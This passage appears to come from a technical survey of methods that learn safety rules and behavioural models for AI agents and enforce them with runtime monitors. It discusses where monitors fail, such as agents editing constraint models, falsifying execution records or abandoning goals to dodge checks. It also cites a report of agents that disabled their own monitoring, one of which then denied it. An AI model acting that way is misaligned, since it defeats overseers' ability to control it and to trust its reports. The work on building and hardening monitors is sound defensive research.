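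At a clinic, for example, the agent first calls a tool that looks up symptoms, then one that analyses the patient's description, and finally one for each suitable department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort might need both orthopaedics and psychiatry. Some runs call orthopaedics first and others psychiatry, so the program puts both departments on the same level and accepts either order. It then splits the run into two shorter paths, one to each department. As with Wallace's separate goals, the model can then cover combinations that were not in the traces.

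The program first checks the order of the calls in a new run. If the agent calls a department before looking up the symptoms, the run fails. If the order is normal, the program checks whether the calls fit together in meaning, so it can catch an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The models that Cho and colleagues learn lack this second check because they reduce each call to the name of an activity.

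The program's F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 came from tests in which every abnormal run broke either the expected order or the consistency of meaning, the two things the program checks. In a less tailored test, it also detected attacks by a technology company's own red team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking the company's systems.

TraceAegis depends heavily on the normal runs in its training data being correct, because new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove them. If one bad run reverses two steps that should have a fixed order, TraceAegis may treat them as interchangeable. An expert's mistakes cause the same problem in Wallace's tree, and an agent's own runs are likely to contain more mistakes than an expert's.

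### Warning of failure from partial traces

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns from runs labelled only at the end, as a success or failure. This label doesn't show which earlier steps were signs of trouble, so the method labels every partial trace by whether the run ends in failure within a chosen warning horizon, such as the next three steps. A neural network learns to predict these labels and, at the same time, to sort the agent's steps into 16 or 32 kinds of event that help with the prediction.

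The network updates its estimate of the risk after each step, but a person can't easily see why the estimate has changed. The researchers therefore use the same events to build a finite-state model in which each state has a risk. They adapt Alergia so that it merges two nodes when the failure rates after them are similar, instead of comparing how often each next step occurs. The rates $\hat r_u$ and $\hat r_v$ count as similar if

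$$|\hat r_u - \hat r_v| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{2}{\eta}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_v}}\right)$$

where $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of partial traces that end at each node and $\eta$ is 0.05. Suppose the failure rates are 30% and 50%. With 100 partial traces at each node, the permitted difference is about 27 percentage points, so the nodes pass. With 400 at each, it is about 14 points, so the program keeps them apart. It also requires the nodes to have similar risks after the same next event.

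Huang and colleagues tested the method on web browsing, customer service, command-line work and a set of mixed tasks. They used AUPRC to measure how well it ranked partial traces by risk. AUPRC is higher when the partial traces with the highest scores lead to failure. The network beat the best competing method by an average of 12.0 to 21.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. When they set the alarm threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs, the network flagged 56.1% to 93.0% of failed ones.

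Most of this improvement came from the neural network and the detailed record of each step. A version of the network without the learned events scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher. The events are still useful because the finite-state model depends on them. That model averaged between 5 and 32 states and kept about 91% of the network's AUPRC.

In one telecom case, two agents tried to restore a customer's picture messaging. The runs began the same way, but one agent then checked the network settings and fixed the problem, while the other repeated its repairs and left the phone on 2G. In the failed run, the method's network raised its first alert at step 13 of 20, and the finite-state model showed the run later returning to the same high-risk state. The recorded actions showed what the agent had failed to change. Huang and colleagues have not yet measured how well the method works on new tasks and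 agents, or whether acting on its warnings improves the results.

The learned states can also hide important differences in the risk of failure. In the customer-service model, the researchers added a rule that an agent must read some information between any two changes. At one state, runs that had followed the rule and were ready for another change had a 9.8% risk of failing within three steps, compared with 30.8% for runs that had broken it. The original model gave all runs at that state the same risk of 13.8%.

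They then added five rules specific to retail tasks, based on the store's policies. One allowed an agent to cancel an order only while it was pending, and another required refunds to go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. In one failed run, a customer wanted to return some goods but cared more about exchanging a pair of boots. The agent processed the return first, which changed the order's status and made the exchange impossible.

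Nineteen of the 94 failed runs broke at least one of these rules, but so did 21 of the 265 successful ones. In five of those 21, the store's software never rejected the forbidden action. Anyone who trains a monitor on outcome labels alone will treat all 21 as examples of correct behaviour.

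## Learning rules from runs labelled safe or unsafe

A success label doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule on the way to its goal. If a person labels a run unsafe, a learning program gets an example of behaviour that its model must reject. Expert traces contain no such examples, so Wallace's goal tree can only become more permissive as it covers more of them. With both safe and unsafe runs, a program can also tighten a model that accepts too much.

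### What a negative example adds

A model that accepts every sequence fits any set of positive examples, so Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, add two requirements when they learn a finite-state model. The model may have at most $n$ states, and no other model within that limit may accept all the examples and be stricter, meaning that it accepts only some of the sequences the learned model accepts. Their program starts with a single-state model that accepts every sequence, then repeatedly searches for a stricter one that still accepts all the examples, and stops when there isn't one.

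The choice of $n$ determines how far the model generalises. If $n$ is too large, the model accepts little beyond the examples and raises false alarms on new correct runs. If $n$ is too small, the model accepts wrong behaviour, which correct runs alone cannot reveal.

A negative example can show that a rule is wrong even when the rule fits every positive example. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) illustrates this with a program that has to learn how to find the last letter of a word. Its positive examples are that "laura" ends in "a" and "penelope" ends in "e". The rule "take the second letter" fits both. Only the negative example, that "emma" does not end in "m", shows that the rule is wrong.

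The program can then discard other rules without testing them. If a rule accepts a negative example, it is too general, and so is every more general rule. The program can also rule out everything more specific than a rule that misses a positive example. The puzzle has eight candidate rules, and testing two of them eliminates six. The third test finds a correct rule, which is to reverse the word and take its first letter.

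For Wallace's tree, a negative example would have a slightly different use, which is to reveal a problem with the flights or the model. After the three flights to waypoint AZ-12, the tree accepts a run in which the agent sets its altitude and turns without computing a heading. The tree is already the strictest one that fits the flights, so every other tree that fits them accepts this run too. If a pilot marked the run as wrong, then either one of the flights was a mistake or the tree can't express the pilot's rule. An engineer could then remove the bad flight, or extend the model so that it can require the two optional actions to occur together.

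Negative examples can be hard to get. Roy and colleagues note that collecting them from medical devices or self-driving cars could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. Collecting them from software agents is easier because researchers can let the agents fail in a simulator. Users also produce negative examples when they reject an action an agent asks them to confirm.

### Learning logical rules from both kinds of example

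Inductive logic programming is a family of methods that learn logical rules from positive and negative examples. The user also supplies background knowledge, which consists of facts and relations that the rules may mention. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, illustrate it with four people:

| Person | Builds Lego for a living | Enjoys Lego | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
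| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Claire | No | Yes | No |
| Dave | No | No | No |

The program learns that people who build Lego for a living and enjoy it are happy. Alice's example alone would also fit the rule that everyone is happy. But Bob builds Lego for a living and is unhappy, and Claire is unhappy even though she enjoys Lego, so the rule needs both conditions. Könik and Laird used this kind of learning to work out when an expert starts and stops a subtask.

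*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to safety rules for language-model agents. The rules describe what is forbidden, so unsafe runs are the positive examples and safe runs are the negative ones.

### The rules AutoSpec starts from

AutoSpec revises rules that experts have written. It uses the format of *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), in which each rule has a trigger, a list of checks and a response. For example, one rule triggers when a household robot is about to pour something. It checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant, and stops the robot if it isn't.

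The checks are called predicates. Each is a small program that tests something about an event, such as whether a command deletes files or whether the robot is near a stove, and returns true or false. AutoSpec has 16 to 24 predicates for each domain. A rule combines some of them, and a run counts as unsafe if any rule matches any of its events.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1, an old model by 2026, write rules from examples of risky tasks. Given a guideline to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring. A safe run in which the robot waters a plant would show that this rule is too broad.

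### How AutoSpec revises a rule

AutoSpec repeats four steps:

1. It applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the counterexamples, which are the safe runs it flagged and the unsafe runs it missed.
2. It passes these to ILASP, an existing inductive logic programming system. ILASP looks for the simplest combination of predicates that matches every missed unsafe run and none of the wrongly flagged safe runs.
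3. It uses the predicates in that combination to propose changes to the rules.
4. It tests each proposal on the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves the score. Otherwise it stops.

There are four ways to edit a rule, where $A$ is the existing rule and $p$ is a predicate:

| Edit | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | $A$ and $p$ | Flags fewer runs |
| Add an exception | $A$ and not $p$ | Flags fewer runs |
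| Drop a condition | $A$ without one of its conditions | Flags more runs |
| Add a branch | $A$ or a new rule | Flags more runs |

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

AutoSpec breaks ties by precision, then by the number of unresolved counterexamples, then by the number of rules.

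AutoSpec accepts only edits that improve the score, so it can get stuck. An edit that catches a missed unsafe run may also cause false alarms, which lower the score unless a second edit removes them. AutoSpec therefore also tries several edits at once. When Ma and colleagues allowed only single edits on the code runs, F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

These edits can tighten or loosen the rules, so a later label can undo the effect of an earlier mistake. Deane and Ray's SYMPLEX can also add exceptions, but it learns them from an expert's demonstrations.

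### The network-call example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with 10 unsafe and 15 safe scripts. The starting rule flags any script that makes a network call.

In the first iteration, AutoSpec finds nine safe scripts that the rule flags because they run a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. One predicate identifies package managers, so AutoSpec adds it as an exception. In the second iteration, it finds an unsafe script that the rule misses. This script steals credentials but reaches the network through another program, so the network-call predicate doesn't detect it. ILASP finds that the script reads credentials and contacts an outside host, and AutoSpec adds these two conditions as a new branch. The final rule is

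$$(\text{network call} \land \neg\,\text{package manager}) \;\lor\; (\text{reads credentials} \land \text{external host})$$

Ma and colleagues report that precision is 0.75 after the first iteration. The rule catches nine of the ten unsafe scripts at that point, so it must still flag three safe ones. If the new branch flags no more safe scripts, the other figures follow:

| Rule | Unsafe scripts flagged | Safe scripts flagged | F1 |
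|---|---|---|---|
| Any network call | 9 of 10 | 12 of 15 | 0.58 |
| With the exception | 9 of 10 | 3 of 15 | 0.82 |
| With the new branch | 10 of 10 | 3 of 15 | 0.87 |

Because of the exception, the final rule would accept a script that uses a package manager to install malicious software, unless the script also reads credentials and contacts an outside host. None of the 25 scripts is an example of this, so AutoSpec has no data that would lead it to narrow the exception.

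### AutoSpec's results

The evaluation used 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of a simulated household robot. The 91 unsafe code runs came from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark that covers 25 kinds of risk, with up to four runs of each kind. Ma and colleagues generated the 100 safe code runs with GPT-5.1-Codex. Fifty-two of the robot runs were unsafe, for example because the robot carried liquid near electronics.

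They compared AutoSpec with the expert-written starting rules, with a language model that classified each run after seeing five examples of each kind, and with a version of AutoSpec that ranked predicates by simple statistics instead of using ILASP:

| | Code: precision | Code: recall | Code: F1 | Robot: precision | Robot: recall | Robot: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
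| Language-model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without ILASP | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The starting rules were too broad for code, where they raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe run, and too narrow for the robot tasks, where they raised no false alarms but missed 35 unsafe runs. AutoSpec improved both sets, so it can apparently tighten rules as well as broaden them.

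### How far to trust these scores

According to the paper's protocol, AutoSpec learned from one part of the data and these scores come from the rest. The counts don't fit this description. The starting rules missed 35 unsafe robot runs and had a recall of 0.327, so the number of unsafe runs in the test was

$$\frac{35}{1 - 0.327} = 52$$

Those 52 runs are all the unsafe robot runs in the dataset, and the same count follows from the classifier's and AutoSpec's rows. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same two F1 scores, 0.980 and 0.933, as AutoSpec's results on the runs it learned from.

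For the code results, the same calculation gives 38 unsafe runs for the starting rules, the classifier and the version without ILASP, but 48 for AutoSpec. AutoSpec missed no unsafe runs and had two false alarms, so its precision of 0.960 means it caught 48. With 38 unsafe runs and two false alarms, its F1 would be 0.974 instead of 0.980. The difference is small, but it suggests that AutoSpec's row comes from a different set of runs.

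It's also unclear how much the experts' rules contributed to the code result. AutoSpec reaches 0.980 from a starting rule that flagged nothing, according to the paper's account of how quickly it improves.

In a more reliable test, Ma and colleagues let AutoSpec learn from a random 70% of the runs and tested it on the other 30%. F1 on the new runs was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robot. The robot score is below the classifier's 0.881, though the two come from different sets of runs. For the robot, precision was 0.800 and recall 0.889. With 30 test runs, AutoSpec most likely caught 16 of 18 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 4 of 12 safe ones, and stopping that many safe tasks would make a robot hard to use.

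This test still gives little evidence of how well the rules handle new kinds of danger. If a risk category has four code runs and 30% of all runs are held back at random, then for any held-back run in that category there is about a 97% chance that AutoSpec learned from at least one of the other three. The paper's aim was to test whether rules transfer between agent configurations, but a random split of the same runs doesn't do that.

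The safe code runs may have made the task easier. The prompts were for harmless operations that resembled the unsafe ones but avoided triggering the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, so this choice of runs favours it. Some difficulty remained, since the starting rules still raised 31 false alarms. But ordinary work includes many harmless actions that do trigger security predicates, such as a developer deleting an old system file, and a test must include them to measure false alarms properly.

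The starting rules may also be a weak baseline on the robot tasks. In AgentSpec's own test on the same benchmark, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote those rules from detailed descriptions of the benchmark's risks. The gap between that result and a recall of 0.327 could come from different rules, labels or runs, and Ma and colleagues don't explain it.

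The comparison with the classifier has a similar weakness, because the classifier was given only ten labelled examples. A version that learned from as many runs as AutoSpec did might do better.

### What practitioners thought of the rules

Ma and colleagues showed ten practitioners four runs, each with its correct label and the explanations given by AutoSpec's rules and by the classifier. The practitioners had all worked with machine learning systems for more than a year. They rated each method from 1 to 5:

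| | AutoSpec | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How easy it is to see why it made a decision | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy it is to improve | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in using it in production | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The practitioners could suggest exact edits to a rule, but they doubted that rewording the classifier's prompt would fix one mistake without causing others. Being able to edit rules exactly is an advantage for a constraint model, because people need to be able to read and correct it.

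Ma and colleagues' study measured opinions, though, while Wallace's study of five programmers measured how long they took to find a fault, which is a better test of whether a description is useful. Ma and colleagues' participants also knew the correct label for every run, so they didn't have to discover that a rule was wrong. A rule can be easy to read even when it has a bad exception, like the one for package managers.

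### Limits of a fixed list of predicates

AutoSpec can combine only the predicates it already has. Cropper and Dumančić describe this as a general problem with inductive logic programming, since most systems can use only the background knowledge a user provides. For example, if nobody supplies an operation for removing the first letter of a word, a system may be unable to learn how to find the last letter. Some systems can invent new predicates, but the field still relies heavily on people to supply them.

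The search grows quickly with the number of predicates, so adding every predicate that might be useful isn't a good solution. A rule can require, forbid or ignore each predicate, which gives $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, possible rules with 16 predicates and about 282 billion with 24, even before AutoSpec combines several rules. ILASP makes the search manageable by selecting a few predicates that separate the current counterexamples.

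If a safe run and an unsafe run have the same predicates at every step, no rule over those predicates can separate them. The runs may differ only in timing. A robot that leaves the kitchen for a minute with the stove on may produce the same list of events as one that leaves for an hour. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) adds facts about the delays between events, so that an ordinary learning program can separate such runs without handling time itself.

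Labels help an engineer find gaps in the predicates. Ma and colleagues note that any counterexamples left when AutoSpec stops show where a new predicate would help. Expert traces alone can't reveal that a model is too loose, because such a model still fits all of them.

A predicate can also give the wrong answer. One that o1 wrote for AgentSpec was supposed to recognise things that are unsafe to heat, but it missed a kettle full of wine. Any rule that uses a faulty predicate will make the same mistake.

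### What a label on a whole run leaves out

The labels in AutoSpec's evaluation apply to whole runs, but its rules apply to single events. If a run is safe, no rule should match any of its events. If it's unsafe, a rule should match at least one, but the label doesn't show which, so it gives less information than a safe label.

Suppose every unsafe run has a robot pick up a laptop and later put it beside a lit stove, and no safe run involves a laptop. A rule against picking up laptops would classify every run correctly. AutoSpec might well learn this rule, because ILASP is biased towards the combination with the fewest predicates. The robot could never move a laptop, even to a desk. Labelling each action separately would prevent this, because the pick-up would be labelled safe.

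The code runs average only 1.4 events, so a label on the run usually also identifies the action. The robot runs average 5.1 events, which may be one reason AutoSpec did worse on them.

Some dangers also come from a combination of actions. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads credentials, which may be harmless, and then contacts an outside service in a later step. But AutoSpec's encoding requires all the predicates in a combination to hold for the same event, so the learned rule would catch a single script that does both and miss an agent that does them in two separate calls. A predicate could check for the earlier step, but someone would have to write it. Ma and colleagues leave rules about the order of events to future work.

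The AutoSpec paper expects labels in practice to come from users who approve or reject an agent's proposed actions. Such labels would apply to single actions, which would solve the laptop problem, but the evaluation didn't test them. They could also be less accurate than labels that researchers assign carefully. A user who approves requests out of habit would mark dangerous actions as safe, and AutoSpec could then add exceptions that allow them.

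Even an accurate label doesn't include the reason for the judgement. *RePolicy* (2026) therefore pairs each artificial training run with a policy that applies to it, so that a learning program receives the requirement as well as the label.

A program could also ask for the labels it needs. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a teacher labels runs and answers questions in ordinary language while a program learns a rule about the order of events. The program found the correct rule in every benchmark test with few questions. In the laptop example, the program would only need to ask whether the robot may carry a laptop to a desk. The method assumes a limit on the size of the rule, and the researchers have not yet tried it with human teachers or with wrong labels.

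### Rules about order remain an open problem

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), lists ten open problems in checking language-model agents. One is that writing formal rules takes expert effort, which is hard to get for every kind of task. They suggest learning temporal rules, such as "authenticate before accessing data", from agent runs labelled safe or unsafe.

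Their systematic search ended on 29 May 2026, before AutoSpec appeared in June. AutoSpec would fill only part of this gap, because each of its rules describes a single event.

Researchers have studied this kind of learning extensively outside work on language-model agents. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* cites tools that learn rules about order from thousands of labelled traces. Applying these tools to agents will require longer runs than most in AutoSpec's code dataset. Those runs average 1.4 events, so more than half must consist of a single event and contain no order to learn.

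## Checking decisions while the agent runs

Comparing finished traces can show a developer what to repair, but only after the agent has acted. A runtime check has to evaluate each decision before the outcome of the run is known. What it can prevent depends on when it examines the decision and whether it works inside or outside the agent.

### When and where to check

In *S-Assess*, Wallace sorts monitors by when they check the agent and whether they are part of it. A planning-time check examines the agent's intended steps before it starts them. An execution-time check examines each goal or action just before or just after the agent takes it up. An external monitor runs as a separate process, while a self-assessment monitor is part of the agent.

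| Monitor | What it can examine | Can it prevent an act? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| External, at planning time | The plan the agent submits | Yes, by rejecting the plan | The agent withholds its plan or departs from it |
| External, at execution time | The agent's outward actions | Only if actions have to pass through it | It misses wrong goals and anything the agent does out of view |
| Self-assessment, at planning time | The plan and the goals behind it | Yes, by changing the plan | The situation changes, or the agent acts without a complete plan |
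| Self-assessment, at execution time | The goals and actions the agent is considering | Yes, before the agent commits itself | A fault in the agent can damage the monitor |

Wallace expected that an external monitor would watch the running agent as an onlooker would, so it would find errors only after the agent had made them. Such a monitor can still be useful because it can watch several agents at once and enforce a rule on the group, such as that two aircraft must not attack the same target.

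An external monitor can also prevent errors by language-model agents, because they act through tool calls that another program can hold back. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, which enforces the written rules that come with "skills", packages of instructions and tools that an agent can load. In a test on 152 recorded runs, the monitor flagged 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and 8 of the 80 that didn't.

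The monitor missed some violations because it couldn't observe the actions involved. In one run, the rules required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that wrote the archive and immediately deleted the original. The monitor recorded only the call to the script, so neither the write nor the deletion appeared in the trace.

In self-assessment, the monitor reads the agent's goals directly, so the agent can't withhold its intentions. A designer can build the monitor into the architecture, the general system that runs the agent's rules, so that the agent's programmers hardly need to think about it. For S-Assess, Wallace instead added the monitor as an extra set of rules, which makes it easier to connect to what the agent knows about its task.

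Earlier self-assessment systems worked mostly at planning time. Wallace mentions one that made its plans obey a set of constraints but had no check while carrying them out. Another, CIRCA, planned real-time tasks such as flying an aircraft so as to avoid failure states. During the flight, it could only replan if it met a state it hadn't anticipated. Wallace considers planning-time checks insufficient because the world can change after the agent plans, and many agents never make a complete plan before acting.

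Language-model agents may also fail to follow a plan they have made. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that checks at both times. A language model writes a plan, an automated prover tests whether every path through it obeys the rules, and a monitor then checks each tool call. The researchers added these parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks and counted rule violations:

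| Parts in use | Violations with GPT-5.4-mini | Violations with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 13 | 27 |
| Checked plan | 10 | 24 |
| Checked plan made from reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with a check before each call | 0 | 0 |

Checking the plan removed only three violations for each model. The agent could still depart from the plan, and the prover sometimes failed to verify a plan within the eight retries allowed. This is good evidence that a planning-time check can't replace an execution-time check for preventing violations. The plan was more useful for helping the agent recover after the monitor blocked a call.

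### How S-Assess checks a proposed step

A Soar agent makes each decision in three stages. It identifies the goals and actions it could take up next, which Soar programmers call operators, then ranks them and selects one. S-Assess is a set of 62 Soar rules that intervenes between the ranking and the selection:

1. Throughout the task, it records what the agent has done in an execution model. This is a tree like the constraint model, but it contains only the goals and actions so far.
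2. Before each decision, it adds a temporary node to the execution model under the current goal.
3. It puts each proposed operator into that node in turn and compares the result with the constraint model. It only has to look at the temporary node and its siblings, because ordering constraints apply only between children of the same goal.
4. It rejects the operators that don't fit and keeps the agent's own ranking of the others. The agent then selects the best one left.
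5. If no operator is left, it raises an exception, a signal that the agent has proposed nothing it can safely do.

The check requires a small change to the agent, which must express its preferences between operators as numbers. Soar normally selects an operator as soon as the agent's rules have produced ordinary preferences, which would leave no time for the check. S-Assess first removes the operators that fail the check, then converts the numbers for the rest into ordinary Soar preferences.

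An operator is a misfit if the constraint model has no node for it under the current goal, or if it would break an ordering constraint. Wallace's description of a fully consistent execution model also requires every Always node to be present. Applied literally to a goal in progress, this would reject the first of any three required actions, because the other two are still missing. Wallace doesn't explain how the library handles this, but an engineer could get sensible results by accepting an operator $x$ when all of the following hold:

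- The model has a node for $x$ under the current goal.
- The agent has not yet done anything that must come after $x$.
- The agent has already done every Always sibling that must come before $x$.

The model for reaching waypoint AZ-12 shows how this works. After two flights, it required all three actions, with set-heading last. After the third, set-altitude and compute-heading were Sometimes nodes. Suppose an agent has just set its altitude and is considering three possible next steps:

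| Proposed step | Model from two flights | Model from three flights |
|---|---|---|
| compute-heading | Accept | Accept |
| set-heading | Reject | Accept |
| contact the control tower | Reject | Reject |

The model from two flights requires compute-heading and requires it to come before set-heading. If the agent turned now, it could only compute the heading too late or not at all, and the model forbids both. If the agent had ranked set-heading first and compute-heading second, the check would therefore reject its first choice and the agent would compute the heading. In the model from three flights, compute-heading is optional, so the agent can turn straight away. After the turn, the check would reject compute-heading, because the order still applies whenever both actions occur.

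As long as the ordering constraints don't form a cycle, these conditions never leave the agent in a position from which it can't finish correctly. The check accepts a step only when every required action that must precede it is done, so any missing required action can still come later without breaking an ordering constraint. The agent may still get stuck if its own rules never propose the missing action, and S-Assess can't propose it.

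An agent that follows a ready-made plan may propose only the next step, so S-Assess can accept or reject that step but has no alternatives to choose from. If S-Assess rejects the step, the agent has to plan again or it may halt. Wallace suggests also checking such agents during planning, when they are still comparing options.

Wallace describes checking labels, order and position in the tree, but doesn't mention parameters. An agent that turned towards the wrong waypoint at the right moment would pass, unless an engineer added a test that each parameter's value is in the permitted set or range.

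### Why a missing action shows up late

An unfinished run can be judged wrong with certainty only if no later action could correct it. An agent that turns too early has broken the required order, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. Under the model learned from three flights, an agent that has set its altitude but not yet turned has made no error, because it may still turn. The turn counts as missing only when the agent closes the goal, for example by starting to return to base.

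In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) use this distinction in designing a monitor for agents that test computer security. They prove that the monitor enforces safety properties, which are rules whose violation can always be seen after a finite number of steps. Their proof doesn't cover rules that require something to happen eventually.

An engineer can move an Always node into the enforceable group by treating the closing of a goal as a separate step. The rule "always turn" then becomes "turn before closing Achieve-Waypoint", which is an ordering constraint. The check can reject Return-to-Base until the agent has turned.

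This is a problem when the agent has a good reason to leave a goal unfinished. If an intruder appears before the aircraft turns, the check would make the agent finish with the waypoint before responding to the intruder. The agent would need a way to mark a goal as abandoned, as experts do when they annotate their flights. But a faulty agent could then avoid the check by abandoning goals it should finish.

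The check also reports no violation if the goal is never completed. An agent could fly past the waypoint and keep flying straight without breaking any rule about order. A deadline would make this detectable. The rule language of Li and colleagues can require a response within a given number of events, so a monitor can detect the violation as soon as that number has passed. Wallace's tree stores no deadlines. A program could learn one from the longest delay in the expert's flights, but a limit learned from only a few flights would be too tight, like the tree's other numerical ranges.

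SOTERIA, by He and colleagues, uses both kinds of check. Before each tool call, the monitor adds the call to the record of the run, without a result, and tests whether the longer record breaks a rule. This resembles Wallace's temporary node. Once the tool has run, the monitor adds the result and tests any rule that depends on it. At the end of the task, it looks for duties the agent hasn't carried out.

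In one example, an airline's rules forbid cancelling a reservation if the customer has already flown part of it. The agent looks up the reservation and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the agent must first check for flown segments. The agent checks, finds that no segments have been flown, and tries again, and the monitor accepts the cancellation. The rule requires the check to cover the same reservation and to show no flown segments, whereas Wallace's tree could require only that some check come first.

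An agent may have until the end of a task to fulfil a duty, such as reading a file back after writing it to confirm the contents. A monitor can't report a violation straight after the write, because the agent may still read the file later. By the end of the task, the agent may have based much of its other work on a damaged file. If the tree had a separate goal for each document, the monitor could detect the omission when the agent moved on to the next document, but it would have to identify the agent's current goal, which tool calls don't include.

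### What happens to steps the model doesn't mention

S-Assess rejects any operator that has no node under the current goal, but SOTERIA's monitor normally accepts any call that no rule forbids. SOTERIA also has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the verified plan. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer asks an agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the agent tries to look up the second reservation just before the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup, although it is harmless, while normal mode allows it.

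Li and colleagues' results suggest that a list of permitted steps can cause many false alarms. They tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of permissions, on the same 80 correct runs they used for their own monitor. Progent flagged 47 of these runs because its policies rarely listed every safe command or file path. It also missed 32 of the 72 runs that broke a rule.

A tree learned from a few expert flights is likely to have the same gaps. But it can catch a new kind of wrong action only by rejecting whatever the expert never did, since nobody has written a rule against that action. An engineer could reduce false alarms by listing harmless actions, such as reading an instrument, that the check should accept under any goal.

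SOTERIA had no violations in its main tests, which covered 207 tasks and four language models. But the researchers counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforced, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. The lack of violations therefore shows that the monitor applied its rules reliably, but not whether the rules were good. A language model drafted the rules from written policies and the researchers checked them by hand, which took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks.

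SOTERIA's effect on task completion varied. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation under SOTERIA, compared with 56.0% under the best competing method. On a set of longer tasks with files and documents, the same model completed 30.2% with no guardrail, though it broke a rule in most of those, and 18.6% with SOTERIA. In five repeated trials of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, with fewer attempts at planning, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

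### The test of S-Assess

Wallace tested S-Assess on an agent with one goal, satisfying its hunger, and six actions for getting, preparing and eating food. To imitate programming errors, Wallace let the agent's rules suggest the actions in any order. The agent could preheat the oven repeatedly, for example, and without S-Assess it would reach its goal only by chance.

Wallace wrote six constraint models for this task. They included a model that fixed the order of all the actions, one that fixed only part of the order, some with Sometimes actions, and one that permitted only some of the actions the agent proposed. The agent performed the task 50 times under each model, and it conformed to the model in all 300 runs.

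This would be very unlikely without the check. Even an agent that did each of the six actions once in random order would match a fixed order in only one run out of $6! = 720$. The result shows that the library can enforce a constraint model on an agent whose own rules are almost useless.

The test doesn't show whether a model learned from an expert would be worth enforcing. Wallace wrote the models by hand, so they had no accidental constraints from too few traces and had lost no real constraints through an expert's mistake. The test also gives no false-alarm rate, because each model was correct by definition and so every rejection was too.

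The task was also easy because the agent's rules could suggest any of its actions, so an acceptable one was probably available at almost every step. A real agent with a missing or mistaken rule may propose only a single wrong action. The library would then raise an exception, and the test provides little evidence about what happens next. The tree also had only one goal, so the task did not test the harder problem of deciding when a subgoal has ended.

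Conforming to the model doesn't ensure progress either, since the tree would still let the agent preheat the oven ten times in a row.

### Protecting the monitor from the agent

S-Assess keeps its constraint model and execution model in the same working memory as the agent's own data. Wallace therefore requires programmers to ensure that the agent never changes either model. Wallace expects this to be trivial for most agents, because S-Assess uses a separate area of the memory, and proposes a read-only interface as future work.

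The check relies on the agent's rules not changing the constraint model, which is awkward because the library is meant for agents whose rules are wrong. A faulty rule that changed compute-heading from Always to Sometimes would allow the agent to turn too early. The record of past behaviour matters just as much, because if the agent could add a compute-heading that never happened, the check would accept the turn even with the constraint model unchanged.

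According to David and colleagues, people usually assume that a monitor of this kind is tamper-proof, always runs, and can be reviewed. S-Assess is easy to review because it has only 62 rules, but it is weaker on the other two points. The agent can write to S-Assess's data, and the check is sure to run only if the programmer has used numeric preferences throughout. One leftover Soar preference might let the agent select an operator before the check has run. Wallace also notes that two simple rules can make the same agent run without S-Assess, which is convenient for testing but shows how easily someone could switch the check off.

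ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then denied it.

Moving the monitor to a separate process protects its memory but takes away its direct view of the agent's goals. An engineer could keep most of the protection and most of the visibility by having the architecture send each proposed goal and action to the monitor and wait for its verdict. The architecture would have to do this rather than the agent, since a faulty agent might misreport its goals.

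This would be practical in Soar, which stores goals in a known place. A language-model agent has no comparable list, so the monitor would have to rely on what the agent writes about its goals. The monitor doesn't need to rely on the agent's account of its actions if the tools record them. The agent must not be able to use those tools to access the monitor's rules or logs. Otherwise, an agent that can edit files could change the rules while trying to fix an error message.

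### How small error rates add up

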